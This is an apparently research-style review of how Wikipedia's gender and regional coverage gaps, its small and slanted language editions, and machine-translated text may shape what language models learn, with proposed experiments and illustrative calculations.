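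A cheaper experiment could use LMEnt's marked copy of Wikipedia. Researchers could delete the articles on randomly chosen subjects, keep every mention of those subjects in other articles, and train a small model on the remaining text. Comparing it with a model trained on the full text would show how much a model learns from a subject's own article beyond what it learns about that subject from the rest of Wikipedia.

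## Who edits Wikipedia, and the gaps by gender and region

A scientist who passes Wikipedia's notability test still has no article until an editor decides to write one. About 80% of editors are men, so their interests could affect which people Wikipedia covers. Where editors live may also affect which places they write about. English Wikipedia has about four biographies of men for each one of a woman, and Africa gets far less coverage than Western Europe.

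In one test, language models recognised male computer scientists better than female ones. It's unclear whether Wikipedia causes such gaps, because editors and models both rely on published sources that contain less about women. Wikipedia's coverage of women has also improved while the share of women among its editors has hardly changed.

### Who the editors are

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys active editors every two years in a study called Community Insights. In the 2024 results, 80% of editors identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and 4% preferred not to say, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). The figures add up to more than 100% because editors could choose several answers. Women made up 13% of editors in the previous survey, according to Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia's U.S. editors* (2023). In the United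 States, women make up 16% to 18% of editors. The Foundation sent out its next survey on April 16, 2026, but its task page, *Community Insights 2026*, listed no results as of June 27.

The Foundation samples editors from different groups and weights their answers so that a group with many replies doesn't count for too much. This can't correct the result if women within a group are less willing to reply than men. Hill and Shaw found signs of this when they compared American readers in an older survey with those in a nationally representative one. Women were 40% of readers in the older survey and 49% in the representative one. Assuming that female editors were just as reluctant to answer as female readers, Hill and Shaw raised the estimated share of women among all editors from 12.7% to 16.1%. A correction of the same size would raise today's 14% to about 18%, though the Foundation now recruits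 people differently.

In a 2009 Foundation survey, men had also made twice as many edits as women on average. If that still held, women would make only about 8% of the edits by men and women, less than their share of editors.

Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, started from articles instead. With a colleague, they chose 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, and looked at the most active editors between January 2021 and March 2025. This gave 800 observations, each pairing one editor with one article. In 14.2% of them, the editor publicly identified as female. In 67.9%, according to the available data, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

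The 14.2% is very close to the survey's 14%, but it counts only women who state their gender in public. If half of the observations came from editors who didn't state theirs, women would account for about 28% of the rest. An editor who is active on five of the articles also counts five times. The location figure is even less certain, because an earlier version of the study (Baker, in *Wikipedia as a Sociological Phenomenon*) gives 68% for discussion on talk pages, not for the share of editors.

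Most editors use pseudonyms, and Johnson and colleagues warn that those who describe themselves on their user pages differ from other registered editors. This makes it hard to link an article's contents to the gender or country of its editors.

### Which subjects editors choose

Editors mostly write about what interests them. Women who read Wikipedia view proportionally more biographies of women and more health articles than male readers do, according to Diff's *Wikipédia à l’heure des innovations numériques* (2026). If editors' interests differ in the same way, a mostly male group will write less about these subjects.

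Evidence from university courses fits this idea only loosely. Between 2010 and 2014, women made up 61% of the students who edited Wikipedia through Wiki Education's courses. The students' work shifted Wikipedia's content from popular culture, science and technology towards the social sciences and humanities. However, a sociology student will probably edit articles on sociology whatever their gender, so the choice of courses may explain most of the shift.

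Editors also decide which articles to remove. Tripodi's 2021 study found that women were the subjects of 41% of the biographies that editors nominated for deletion in April 2017, but of only 17% of all published biographies. A woman's biography was therefore

(41 / 17) / (59 / 83) ≈ 3.4

times as likely as a man's to face a nomination. That probably overstates how differently editors treated similar articles. Editors are more likely to challenge a new biography than one that has been there for ten years, and the new ones may have included more women. If women were 30% of new biographies, to use a made-up number, and editors nominated only new ones, the ratio would fall to 1.6. A nomination also isn't a deletion, and these figures don't include the gender of the editors who made the nominations.

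The best evidence that editors' choices matter comes from Women in Red, a project that since 2015 has organised editors to write missing biographies of women. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study by Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar of 5,825 biology professors at American research universities. Until 2018, the women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography. By 2022 this had reversed, and in 2024 the women were 25% more likely to have one. Members of Women in Red had created 78 of the 163 biographies of these women written since 2015.

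Other editors might have written some of the 78 later anyway. Still, coverage of this group changed a lot in a decade. Women made up 13% of all editors in one recent Foundation survey and 14% in the next, so a large change in who edits probably didn't cause the reversal. An organised group can apparently change which people Wikipedia covers while most editors are still men.

### Length and wording

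Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar found that editors revised the biographies of women biology professors as often as those of men with similar careers. The women's biographies also tended to be longer, even when the professors' papers were equally well cited. This may be because people in projects such as Women in Red set out to write full biographies. Editors could still write less about women who have articles in other fields. Katherine Maher, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, has argued that subjects popular with the mostly male editors attract more edits.

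Biology professors are a small group, though, and editors who treat men and women equally there may not do so for actors or politicians. A fair test has to compare men and women with similar careers, because a head of state will have a longer article than a local councillor for reasons unrelated to gender.

*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, cites work showing that the terms and images in its articles tend to reflect existing gender bias. A 2015 study found that articles about women link more to men. An article might describe a painter mainly through her husband and her teacher. A model trained on many such articles could learn to describe women this way even if its training data included all the facts of their careers.

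None of this shows that male editors cause the difference in wording. A newspaper profile may already have introduced the painter as somebody's wife, and the editor may have followed it. As with political slant, researchers would have to compare articles with their sources to find out where the wording came from.

### What the 20% figure means

In June 2024, English Wikipedia had almost 400,000 biographies of women, about 20% of all its biographies. The share was 15.53% when editors first measured it, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top 10 Wikipedia Stories of 2024*. On French Wikipedia, the share rose from 14% in 2016 to 20% in 2024. Diff credits the rise to projects that add biographies of women.

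Women's share of all biographies changes slowly because the total includes everything editors have written since 2001. If women are 20% of about 2 million biographies, there are 400,000 biographies of women and 1.6 million of men. To reach equal numbers, editors would need to add 1.2 million biographies of women and none of men. If half of all new biographies were of women, editors would need to add 400,000 biographies in total to bring women's share to just 25%. Even if editors started treating men and women equally tomorrow, the Wikipedia text used to train a model ten years later would still contain far more about men.

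Whether 20% is a low share of biographies for women depends on the baseline. It is far below their share of the world's population, which is about half, but most biographies are of people with public careers, and for centuries most such careers were closed to women. A better baseline for judging the notability rule is the share of women among the people other publications write about.

Scientific journals provide one measure of that. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* describes a set of 190,350 articles about people in Web of Science, a large index of journals. Among the articles whose titles allowed an algorithm to identify the person's gender, the share about women rose until the 1970s and then stayed at around 20% up to 2014, so by this baseline Wikipedia has no gender gap.

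The match may be a coincidence, because the journals cover a different mix of people than Wikipedia does. Wikipedia has many biographies of athletes, and journals probably have few. Women's share in the journals also varies by field, from almost 24% in the arts and humanities to just over 12% in technology and the physical sciences. Comparing people within one profession avoids this problem, and it gives a different result for the biology professors.

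| Biographies | Baseline | Women in the baseline | Women among the biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on English Wikipedia | World population | about 50% | about 20% |
| All on English Wikipedia | People in biographical articles in journals | about 20% | about 20% |
| American biology professors, 2024 | All professors in the study | 36% | about 41% |

The 41% is an estimate based on the numbers of men and women in the study and the 25% difference in their chances of having a biography. So women have fewer than half of these biographies, but their share of the biographies is larger than their share of the professors.

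Studies that try to compare equally notable people disagree too. Wagner and colleagues found in 2016 that women with biographies were slightly more notable than the men, which suggests that editors held women to a higher standard. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* also cites research in which women and people of colour were less likely to have articles than equally notable white men. But among the biology professors with biographies, the women had fewer publications and citations and shorter careers, so editors seem to have held the men to a higher standard, if research output is the right measure of notability.

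A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, which Bayer also reviews in *Women in blue?*, found a similar result to the one in biology. Women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues to have a biography on German Wikipedia, but there was no difference in other fields. Neither the number of articles a professor had published nor the number of awards predicted whether they had a biography.

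The different dates may explain some of the disagreement, because Women in Red had only just started when Wagner and colleagues published their results. Editors may also favour professors because they are easy to find on university websites. A model developer who wants to know how Wikipedia treats women therefore needs separate figures for each profession, preferably from the same year as the copy of Wikipedia in the training data.

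*Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the Wikidata database, cites a study which found that Wikidata reflects the gender diversity of the real world, while Wikipedia amplifies biases. Because the two projects are closely connected, this suggests that Wikipedia's editors add to the imbalance. But the review also describes Wikidata as having far more male-dominated occupations than female-dominated ones, so it isn't a neutral baseline.

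### Coverage by region

Many articles about places and events carry geographic coordinates, so researchers can map them and count them by country. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) summarises several such studies, which found that North America and Western Europe account for a large share of the articles, while much of Africa has few.

In 2013, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found that Wikipedia had more coverage of Germany than of Africa and South America combined, according to *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia's gender gap* (2026). About 1.5 billion people lived on those two continents at the time, and about 80 million in Germany, so Germany had at least about 19 times as much coverage per person.

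As with biographies, the gap would be smaller if the baseline were the number of publications available about each region. Germany has many local newspapers, railway histories and lists of protected buildings that an editor can cite, while a village in Chad may have none. Dividing the number of articles by the number of publications would show how much of the difference comes from the sources, which maps of article counts don't show.

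Editors' location probably matters too, since people often write about where they live. Baker and Al Sawadi's figures suggest that most editors in their sample live in rich countries, but they don't show what those editors would write about if they lived elsewhere. Researchers could test the effect of location by following editors who move abroad and checking whether they start to write about their new surroundings.

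The mapping studies also give little information about article quality. A few hundred long articles about one country could easily be more useful to a model than thousands of two-line entries on villages in another, because longer articles contain more facts and repeat the important names.

### What models recognise and recall

A model can have a gender gap in two ways. It may be able to answer questions about many more men than women, as one would expect if its training text is mostly about men. Or it may answer fewer questions correctly about a woman than about an equally well-known man. Wikipedia's 20% is relevant to the first gap, but most tests of models measure the second, because researchers choose a list of people and ask the model about each one.

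*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) introduces NameRank, a score for how well models recognise a name. The researchers inferred each person's gender from their first name, dropped ambiguous names and compared the scores of men and women within each profession. A positive difference means the models recognised men better.

| Profession | Gap in favour of men | How the researchers interpret it |
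|---|---|---|
| Computer science professors | 0.085 | Significant (p = 0.004) |
| Writers | 0.015 | Not significant (p = 0.38) |
| Actors | 0.21 | Excluded, because the men and women differed in fame |
| Athletes | 0.27 | Excluded for the same reason |

The results for writers count against a general failure to recognise women. The gap for computer scientists is harder to dismiss, but the researchers don't attribute it to gender alone. Their method often couldn't identify the gender of people with East Asian names, whom the models also tended to recognise less well. The comparison therefore covered mostly people with Western names, and it can't fully separate the effect of gender from that of a name's origin.

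In biology, women are now more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography, and the German survey found the same across science and technology. If this is also true of American computer scientists, the models' better recognition of men must come from somewhere else, such as research papers and the pages that cite them. But computer science may differ from biology, and the models may have trained on older copies of Wikipedia. To find out, researchers could check which of the computer scientists in the test had an article when the training data was collected.

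Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, found another kind of bias by asking models about Olympic sports that have separate events for men and women. When the question didn't specify which, the models frequently gave only the men's results, sometimes without mentioning that they were for men.

This fault is in the model's default assumptions and may not reflect a gap in its knowledge. A model may correctly name the winner of the women's event but still treat "the hockey tournament" as the men's. It could have learned that from newspapers, which often label the women's event but not the men's. If Wikipedia already had complete results for both events, filling gaps in its coverage wouldn't change this default.

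Oyemike and colleagues cite tests of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did much better on some regions and languages than on others. They also surveyed 411 people in Kenya and Nigeria who use AI. Of the 385 whose responses they could classify, 34% had problems with AI answers that were unreliable, poorly supported or irrelevant to where they lived, and 52% had problems with language or cultural fit.

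Those percentages measure the problems users noticed, not how many facts a model gets right. Without the same survey in a country that Wikipedia covers well, such as Canada, they also can't show that users in Kenya and Nigeria have more trouble than others. Some of the problems, such as a chatbot's failure to understand a local accent, have nothing to do with how much Wikipedia coverage a country has.

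### Comparing a model's gap with Wikipedia's

These results don't show whether models' gaps are larger or smaller than Wikipedia's, because the gaps are measured in different units. A difference of 0.085 in a recognition score can't be compared with a 20% share of biographies, and no Wikipedia score corresponds to a model's error when it wrongly treats a question as being about men.

A proper comparison needs the same people on both sides. The list of biology professors would work well because it includes everyone at the universities in the study, with or without an article. Researchers could ask a model where each professor works and what they study, and calculate

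gap = share of women the model identifies / share of men it identifies

In 2024, women were 25% more likely to have a Wikipedia biography, so the equivalent ratio was 1.25. A model with a ratio of 0.9 would have the opposite gap, while one with a ratio of 1.25 would match Wikipedia, though something other than Wikipedia could still be the cause.

The same method would work for regions. Researchers could use each country's census to list every town above a certain size, check which ones have a Wikipedia article, and ask a model which province each town is in. They would need to correct for guessing, because a model is more likely to guess correctly for a country with three provinces than for one with 30.

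### The shared published record

Even if a model's gaps matched Wikipedia's, Wikipedia might not have caused them. Both could come from the work of journalists and academics, who have written less about women and about Africa and from whom Wikipedia's editors and the model both learned. Maher similarly pointed out that Wikipedia depends on secondary sources that have their own biases.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that a share p of the biographical text in a model's training data comes from Wikipedia. If women are the subjects of a share w of Wikipedia's part and a share r of the rest, their share of all the biographical text is

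p × w + (1 − p) × r

When w and r are both 20%, the result is 20% for any p, so removing Wikipedia or training on it ten times would not change the balance between men and women. The figure of about 20% for journals suggests that this may be close to the real case, though journals are only a small part of the training data.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much a more balanced Wikipedia could raise women's overall share of biographical text. If Wikipedia supplied 10% of that text, again a made-up number, and half of its contribution were about women, the overall share would rise from 20% to 23%. If it supplied 1%, the share would rise to 20.3%. Wikipedia's share of biographical text is probably much larger than its share of all text, because most web pages aren't about anyone's life, but finding the exact figure would require a count.

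Better coverage on Wikipedia might still help a model recall particular women while barely changing its overall picture of who becomes a scientist. This is because an article matters most for people whom few other pages mention.

To answer the objection, researchers need cases where Wikipedia and the published record disagree, such as the biology professors. Wikipedia covers the women more often than the men, even though the women with biographies have fewer publications and citations. A model whose knowledge follows Wikipedia should do relatively well on the women, while one whose knowledge follows the research literature should do better on professors with more papers, whether or not they have a Wikipedia article.

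### Women in Red as a natural experiment

Women in Red offers another way to separate Wikipedia's effect on models from that of its sources. Its members add articles about women who had already done their work and received press coverage. In the best case, nothing else in a woman's public record changes when her article appears, so the addition is close to an experiment. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar measured the project's effect on Wikipedia's coverage, but a study of its effect on models would also need two models, one trained on data from before the articles appeared and one on data from after.

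Researchers could then ask both models about two groups of women. The first group got an article between the two dates, and the second had similar careers but still had none at the later date. The estimate is

effect = (new model − old model, with an article) − (new model − old model, without one)

where each term is the percentage of questions answered correctly. If accuracy rose from 20% to 32% for women who got an article and from 20% to 27% for the others, the estimated effect of the article would be 5 points. The subtraction removes the general improvement from one model to the next.

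It can't remove every other influence, because members of Women in Red choose whom to write about and may choose someone because she has just won a prize. As with Strickland, news stories could then explain the improvement. Researchers could leave out women who were in the news around the time their article appeared. Or they could use the project's lists of missing articles to compare women whom members happened to write about earlier with those they wrote about later.

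A single model, such as Olmo 3, might be enough. The copy of Wikipedia in its training data dates from March 2023, so it could include a woman whose article appeared that January but not one whose article appeared in May. The copy's date has nothing to do with the women's careers, so those whose articles appeared shortly before it should be similar in other respects to those whose articles appeared shortly after. Any effect would probably be small, though, because later articles could still reach the model through newer web pages, and training skipped part of the official copy. Researchers would have a better chance of finding an effect in a model trained on the full Pile, which repeats Wikipedia.

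Researchers would also need many more people than the biology study provides, because its 163 new biographies of women are too few to detect an effect of a few points, even with several questions about each woman. Women in Red covers other professions as well, so researchers could draw on all of its work. They could also include women from countries that Wikipedia covers poorly, to see whether an article makes more difference there.

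## Smaller language editions

Wikipedia is a tiny part of the English text that a recent model trains on, and much of its content also appears on other websites. This may not be true in Gujarati or Seediq. Where a language has little other text online, Wikipedia could be the source of much of what a model learns in that language, including any slant or mistakes.

The argument that Wikipedia's rules and gaps pass into models may therefore be strongest for the editions with the fewest editors, though nobody seems to have tested it there directly. The closest experiment, on Persian, suggests that what a model can generate in a language depends heavily on its training text in that language, and that English text fills only a few of the gaps.

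### Wikipedia's share of a language

If a language's Wikipedia has W tokens and all other available text in that language has O tokens, Wikipedia's share is

W / (W + O)

Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles in May 2026, according to Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026). If those articles averaged 1,000 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the edition would have about 31 million tokens. Its share of a model's training data would depend almost entirely on how much other text the data included.

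| Other text in the language | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|
| 60 billion tokens | 0.05% |
| 3 billion tokens | 1% |
| 300 million tokens | 9% |
| 30 million tokens | 51% |

The first row has about as much text as the Persian web collection in the experiment described below. The other rows are hypothetical. Researchers could find the real shares by counting Wikipedia pages and their copies in FineWeb-2, the multilingual set of web pages that the Persian text comes from.

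As with obscure subjects, Wikipedia's overall share of the training text can be misleading. Gujarati Wikipedia could be far less than a thousandth of a model's training text and still be half of its Gujarati text. The share within the language probably matters more than the overall share for grammar and vocabulary, which a model can hardly learn from English. For facts, its importance depends on how well the model can use in Gujarati what it has read in other languages.

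The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little online content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a large online presence. They class 27% of the world's 7,613 living languages as "Invisible Giants", which score above the median for vitality and below it for online presence. They describe these languages as spoken by millions, but neither criterion requires that many speakers.

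Most of these languages can't have much Wikipedia text in a model's training data either, because Wikipedia has just over 300 editions and fewer than one language in 20 has one. Wikipedia can dominate the training data only in languages that have an edition but little other text.

The text of a Wikipedia edition may not reflect a community of editors. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more than six million Wikipedia articles, and one bot, Lsjbot, created almost all of them. A model trained on this edition would mostly learn the bot's sentence patterns and choice of subjects.

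A single edition can also cover several varieties of a language. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) describes a workshop with speakers of Seediq, an Indigenous language of Taiwan with four dialect communities. The organisers asked Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese into Seediq. Community members found the result understandable, but it mixed features of different dialects.

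This was a single demonstration in which Grok retrieved text from the edition as it answered, so it doesn't show the effect of training on the edition. The organisers couldn't tell whether the prompt or the retrieval method caused the mistake. But a model trained on a few thousand pages that all carry the same language label might make the same mistake, and its training data would contain little other Seediq text to correct it.

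### What one edition includes and another omits

Many people assume that English Wikipedia contains everything in the other editions and more. In *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the "English-as-superset" assumption, a term from earlier research, and argue that it persists even among researchers who train models on several editions.

WikiGap is a browser tool that adds facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions to English articles. It highlights the relevant place in the English article and shows the missing facts beside it. To find them, it uses InfoGap, a method that automatically compares articles on the same subject in two languages, sentence by sentence, and picks out facts that only one of them contains. For example, InfoGap's developers found that only Russian Wikipedia mentioned the association of Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, with the war between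 Russia and Ukraine.

In one study, 21 participants answered factual questions about foods with strong cultural ties faster and more accurately with WikiGap than with Wikipedia's usual menu for switching languages. This suggests that English Wikipedia leaves out information that its readers find useful. The study tested only readers, so it doesn't show whether language models can supply that information.

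Two editions can differ without either being biased. Their editors read different newspapers and write for different readers, and a fact that matters in Moscow may be a minor detail in California. The editions also aren't independent. Wang and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which 93% of editors said they read English Wikipedia, though English was a primary language for only 52%. Other research they cite found that bilingual editors often consult English Wikipedia to decide what belongs in an article in another language. Its editorial choices can therefore influence a smaller edition before any model trains on it.

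InfoGap could help test whether models inherit these differences. Researchers could collect facts that appear only in the Russian edition and ask a model about them in Russian and in English. They would have to leave out facts that Russian newspapers also reported, probably including the one about Tim Cook.

### Removing facts from Persian text

If a model trains on both the English and Persian editions, the English edition might fill gaps left by the Persian one or override it where the two disagree. Either effect would require the model to use in Persian what it learned in English.

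In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English web pages and code. They continued its training on Persian web pages, mixing in some English so that it would retain what it had learned.

The researchers chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. Of these, 386 were about subjects known around the world and 114 about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. They removed the facts from the Persian text in several ways and trained a separate model on each version.

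For each fact, the model had to choose between the right answer and four wrong ones. The researchers made the wrong answers hard to rule out. For an Iranian's birthplace, for example, they used other major Iranian cities, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from a Persian name alone.

| Persian training text | Share of Persian text removed | Correct in Persian, all facts | Correct in Persian, facts the model got right in English |
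|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% |

Random guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26% in Persian without any Persian training, so 26% is a more realistic baseline. Removing random sentences did no harm, so the losses in the last two rows came from the missing facts, not from having less text.

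The last row shows how much came from English. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 39.9% right in Persian when it had never read the subject's name in Persian. The English-only model got 27.5% on the same measure, so roughly 12 points came from English knowledge that the model could use in Persian. Restoring the Persian sentences added another 20 points.

Of the facts about the Persian-speaking world that the model got right in English, it also got 25.0% right in Persian, compared with 41.5% for general facts. The 25% figure is very uncertain because it rests on about six correct answers. The model got only 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English, or about 24.

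The more important number is 21.1%, about what guessing would give. The model had hardly learned these facts in English, so there was little to carry over. A typical Persian-related subject came up 284 times in the English text, and a general one 196,000 times. In the Persian text, both kinds came up about equally often.

### Filling gaps and overriding local accounts

These results suggest that English Wikipedia is a poor substitute for a local edition on local subjects. The model scored near the minimum in Persian on subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in English. A minor Persian poet with an English article, even one copied a few times elsewhere, would have far fewer mentions than that. If the Persian text doesn't mention the poet, a model like this one probably won't answer questions about the poet correctly in either language.

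It's less clear whether an English account could override a Persian one, because Oji and colleagues removed facts but didn't add conflicting claims. The Persian sentences had a larger effect than the English text, so a model trained on a local account will probably often use it when answering in the local language.

The risk is greater for famous subjects. Among subjects with one million to ten million English mentions, the model got 51% right in Persian even though its training text never included their names in Persian. Training on the complete Persian text raised that to 82%. English accounts of a world war or an American president could therefore shape a model's answers in a language with little text about them. Researchers could test this by training a model on one version of an invented event in English and another in Persian, varying how often each appears, and asking about the event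 in both languages.

These percentages may not hold for commercial chatbots, partly because the model was small. Persian and English also use different scripts, so the model couldn't connect names by their spelling, as it might between English and Croatian. The English text came from web pages selected for educational value. Those pages may include copied Wikipedia articles, but they aren't a test of Wikipedia itself.

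Larger models may recall more facts without being much better at using them across languages. Oji and colleagues cite this result from ECLeKTic, a test based on facts available in only one language edition of Wikipedia. The ECLeKTic study, however, compared finished models without changing their training text.

### The Croatian edition

A strong slant should be easier to trace into a model than a mild one, and Croatian Wikipedia had one of the strongest on record. Over about a decade, a small group of editors took control of the edition and filled it with narratives associated with the Croatian far right. Milekić (2018) reported in *Croatian-language Wikipedia* that the edition described Jasenovac as a "labour camp". Jasenovac was a concentration camp where the Ustasha, the fascist rulers of wartime Croatia, killed tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma.

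A 2021 Wikimedia Foundation assessment found widespread, deep-rooted bias and disinformation in the edition and concluded that the group had captured it. According to The Signpost (2021), the report's author also pointed to a weakness in the wider Wikimedia movement. Editors had raised the problem through a request for comment, a public discussion open to editors of other editions, but this system had evidently failed to solve it.

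According to Premise 3, Wikipedia's rules and the people who apply them leave regular features in its text. In the Croatian edition, the features came from editors who broke the rules. The neutrality and verifiability rules were supposed to apply there too, but they gave little protection once those editors ran the edition.

If a model learned Croatian Wikipedia's slant, it would use the term "labour camp" or play down the killings more often when asked neutrally in Croatian what Jasenovac was than when asked in English. But Milekić describes historical revisionism as part of mainstream rhetoric in Croatia at the time, so a model could have learned the same account from Croatian newspapers or forums.

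Researchers could test whether Wikipedia was the source by training one model on a 2018 copy of the Croatian edition and another on a corrected version, with the same other Croatian text for both. Nobody seems to have done this.

In the Persian experiment, deleting only the sentences that named both a subject and the answer didn't stop the model from learning the facts. Oji and colleagues think it pieced them together from surrounding sentences. Researchers testing the effect of replacing "labour camp" with "concentration camp" would therefore have to rewrite whole articles, including the ones that mention the camp in passing.

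Jasenovac may also be too well known to show much of an effect. Many texts in Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian describe the camp accurately, and the languages are so similar that a model can probably use training text in one to answer in another. A model is more likely to reproduce the slant on obscure subjects, such as a minor Ustasha official whose only detailed biography is in Croatian Wikipedia. The similarity of the languages could also spread the slant, because a model might repeat that biography when asked about the official in Bosnian.

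The Croatian Wikipedia was severely slanted, but Croatian has plenty of other text online. If a small group took control of an edition in a language with almost nothing else online, a model's training data would contain far less text to offset the slant.

### Machine translation and the loop back into training

Capturing an edition takes a determined group, but a small edition can also fill with poor text because too few people check it. According to Diff, Gujarati Wikipedia had three administrators in May 2026 and 84 editors who had been active in the previous month, or about one active editor for every 370 articles. If someone pastes in a chatbot-written article with invented words or facts, it may stay there for years.

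A developer may later train a new model on the edition, errors included. If people then use that model to write more articles, its mistakes return to Wikipedia and enter the next model's training data. Each round would also make the errors look better established, because more pages would contain them.

How bad this gets depends largely on how many errors editors catch. Suppose that each round adds errors to 1% of an edition's text, that the next model repeats all existing errors, and that editors then correct a fraction c of them. The share of text with errors eventually settles at

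1% × (1 − c) / c

The result is 1% if editors correct half of all errors in each round, and 9% if they correct a tenth. Real models don't copy every error, and they also learn from other text, so these figures only illustrate why the number of editors matters so much.

The best figures on what checking involves come from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using AI. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (Diff, 2026), OKA's founder describes an evaluation of 119 articles in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. About three quarters of their corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

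If the corrections were all of similar length, between 1% and 1.5% of the machine's text had the wrong meaning. That would be one or two sentences in an article of 100, and readers would have no way of knowing which. The founder has an interest in showing that the method works, although he says nobody should publish this text without review. His examples are French, Spanish, German and Portuguese, which have a lot of text online. The rate could be much higher for a language with little text in the model's training data.

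Translation with proper review seems to work quite well. Articles created with Content Translation, Wikipedia's own tool, grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 across the Indian-language editions in three years, and Diff reports that editors delete them less often than articles written from scratch. The lower deletion rate could mean that the translations are good, but it could also be partly because a fluent translation with a full list of references attracts less suspicion.

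A good translation is also the most direct way for English Wikipedia's outlook to reach a model in another language. The translated article keeps the original's choice of facts, sources and balance of views. Because the model is trained on the article in Gujarati, the weak carry-over that Oji and colleagues found is no longer an obstacle. An edition that grows mainly by translating from English could become more accurate but less of a local account.

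Short articles built from templates might do harm in another way. In one version of the Persian experiment, the researchers replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that named the subject but gave no relevant facts. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, lower than when they deleted the sentences. The researchers suggest that the repetitive text weakened what the model had learned in English, or that duplicated text is bad for models in general. Bot-made articles do contain facts, so the comparison with Cebuano is loose, but a model may learn less from six million similar pages than one would expect from their number.

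### Rules against model-written text

English Wikipedia has enough editors to keep much of this text out. On March 20, 2026, they accepted a rule against using language models to create articles after reports of such text had begun to overwhelm them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. The earlier version had banned only generating new articles from scratch.

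The guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Its later wording, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), makes exceptions for basic copyedits to an editor's own writing and for translating articles from another language.

Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once someone has an established history of using AI, editors may revert that person's edits to existing pages without reviewing them. They can also propose deleting articles on which that person is the only significant contributor.

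Other editions have adopted similar rules. Ukrainian Wikipedia did so in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), with exceptions for proofreading and for translation by editors who know both languages and check the result carefully. An edition with three administrators can copy these rules but may have no one to look for violations.

Developers could avoid some of the problem by training on copies of small editions from before chatbots became popular. But they would lose everything people have written since, which may be a large part of a young edition. The copies would also still contain older bot-made articles and machine translations.

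Researchers could check whether the loop already exists by trying to trace one strange error, such as an invented Gujarati word, from a machine-written article into later models and then into other Wikipedia articles written with those models.
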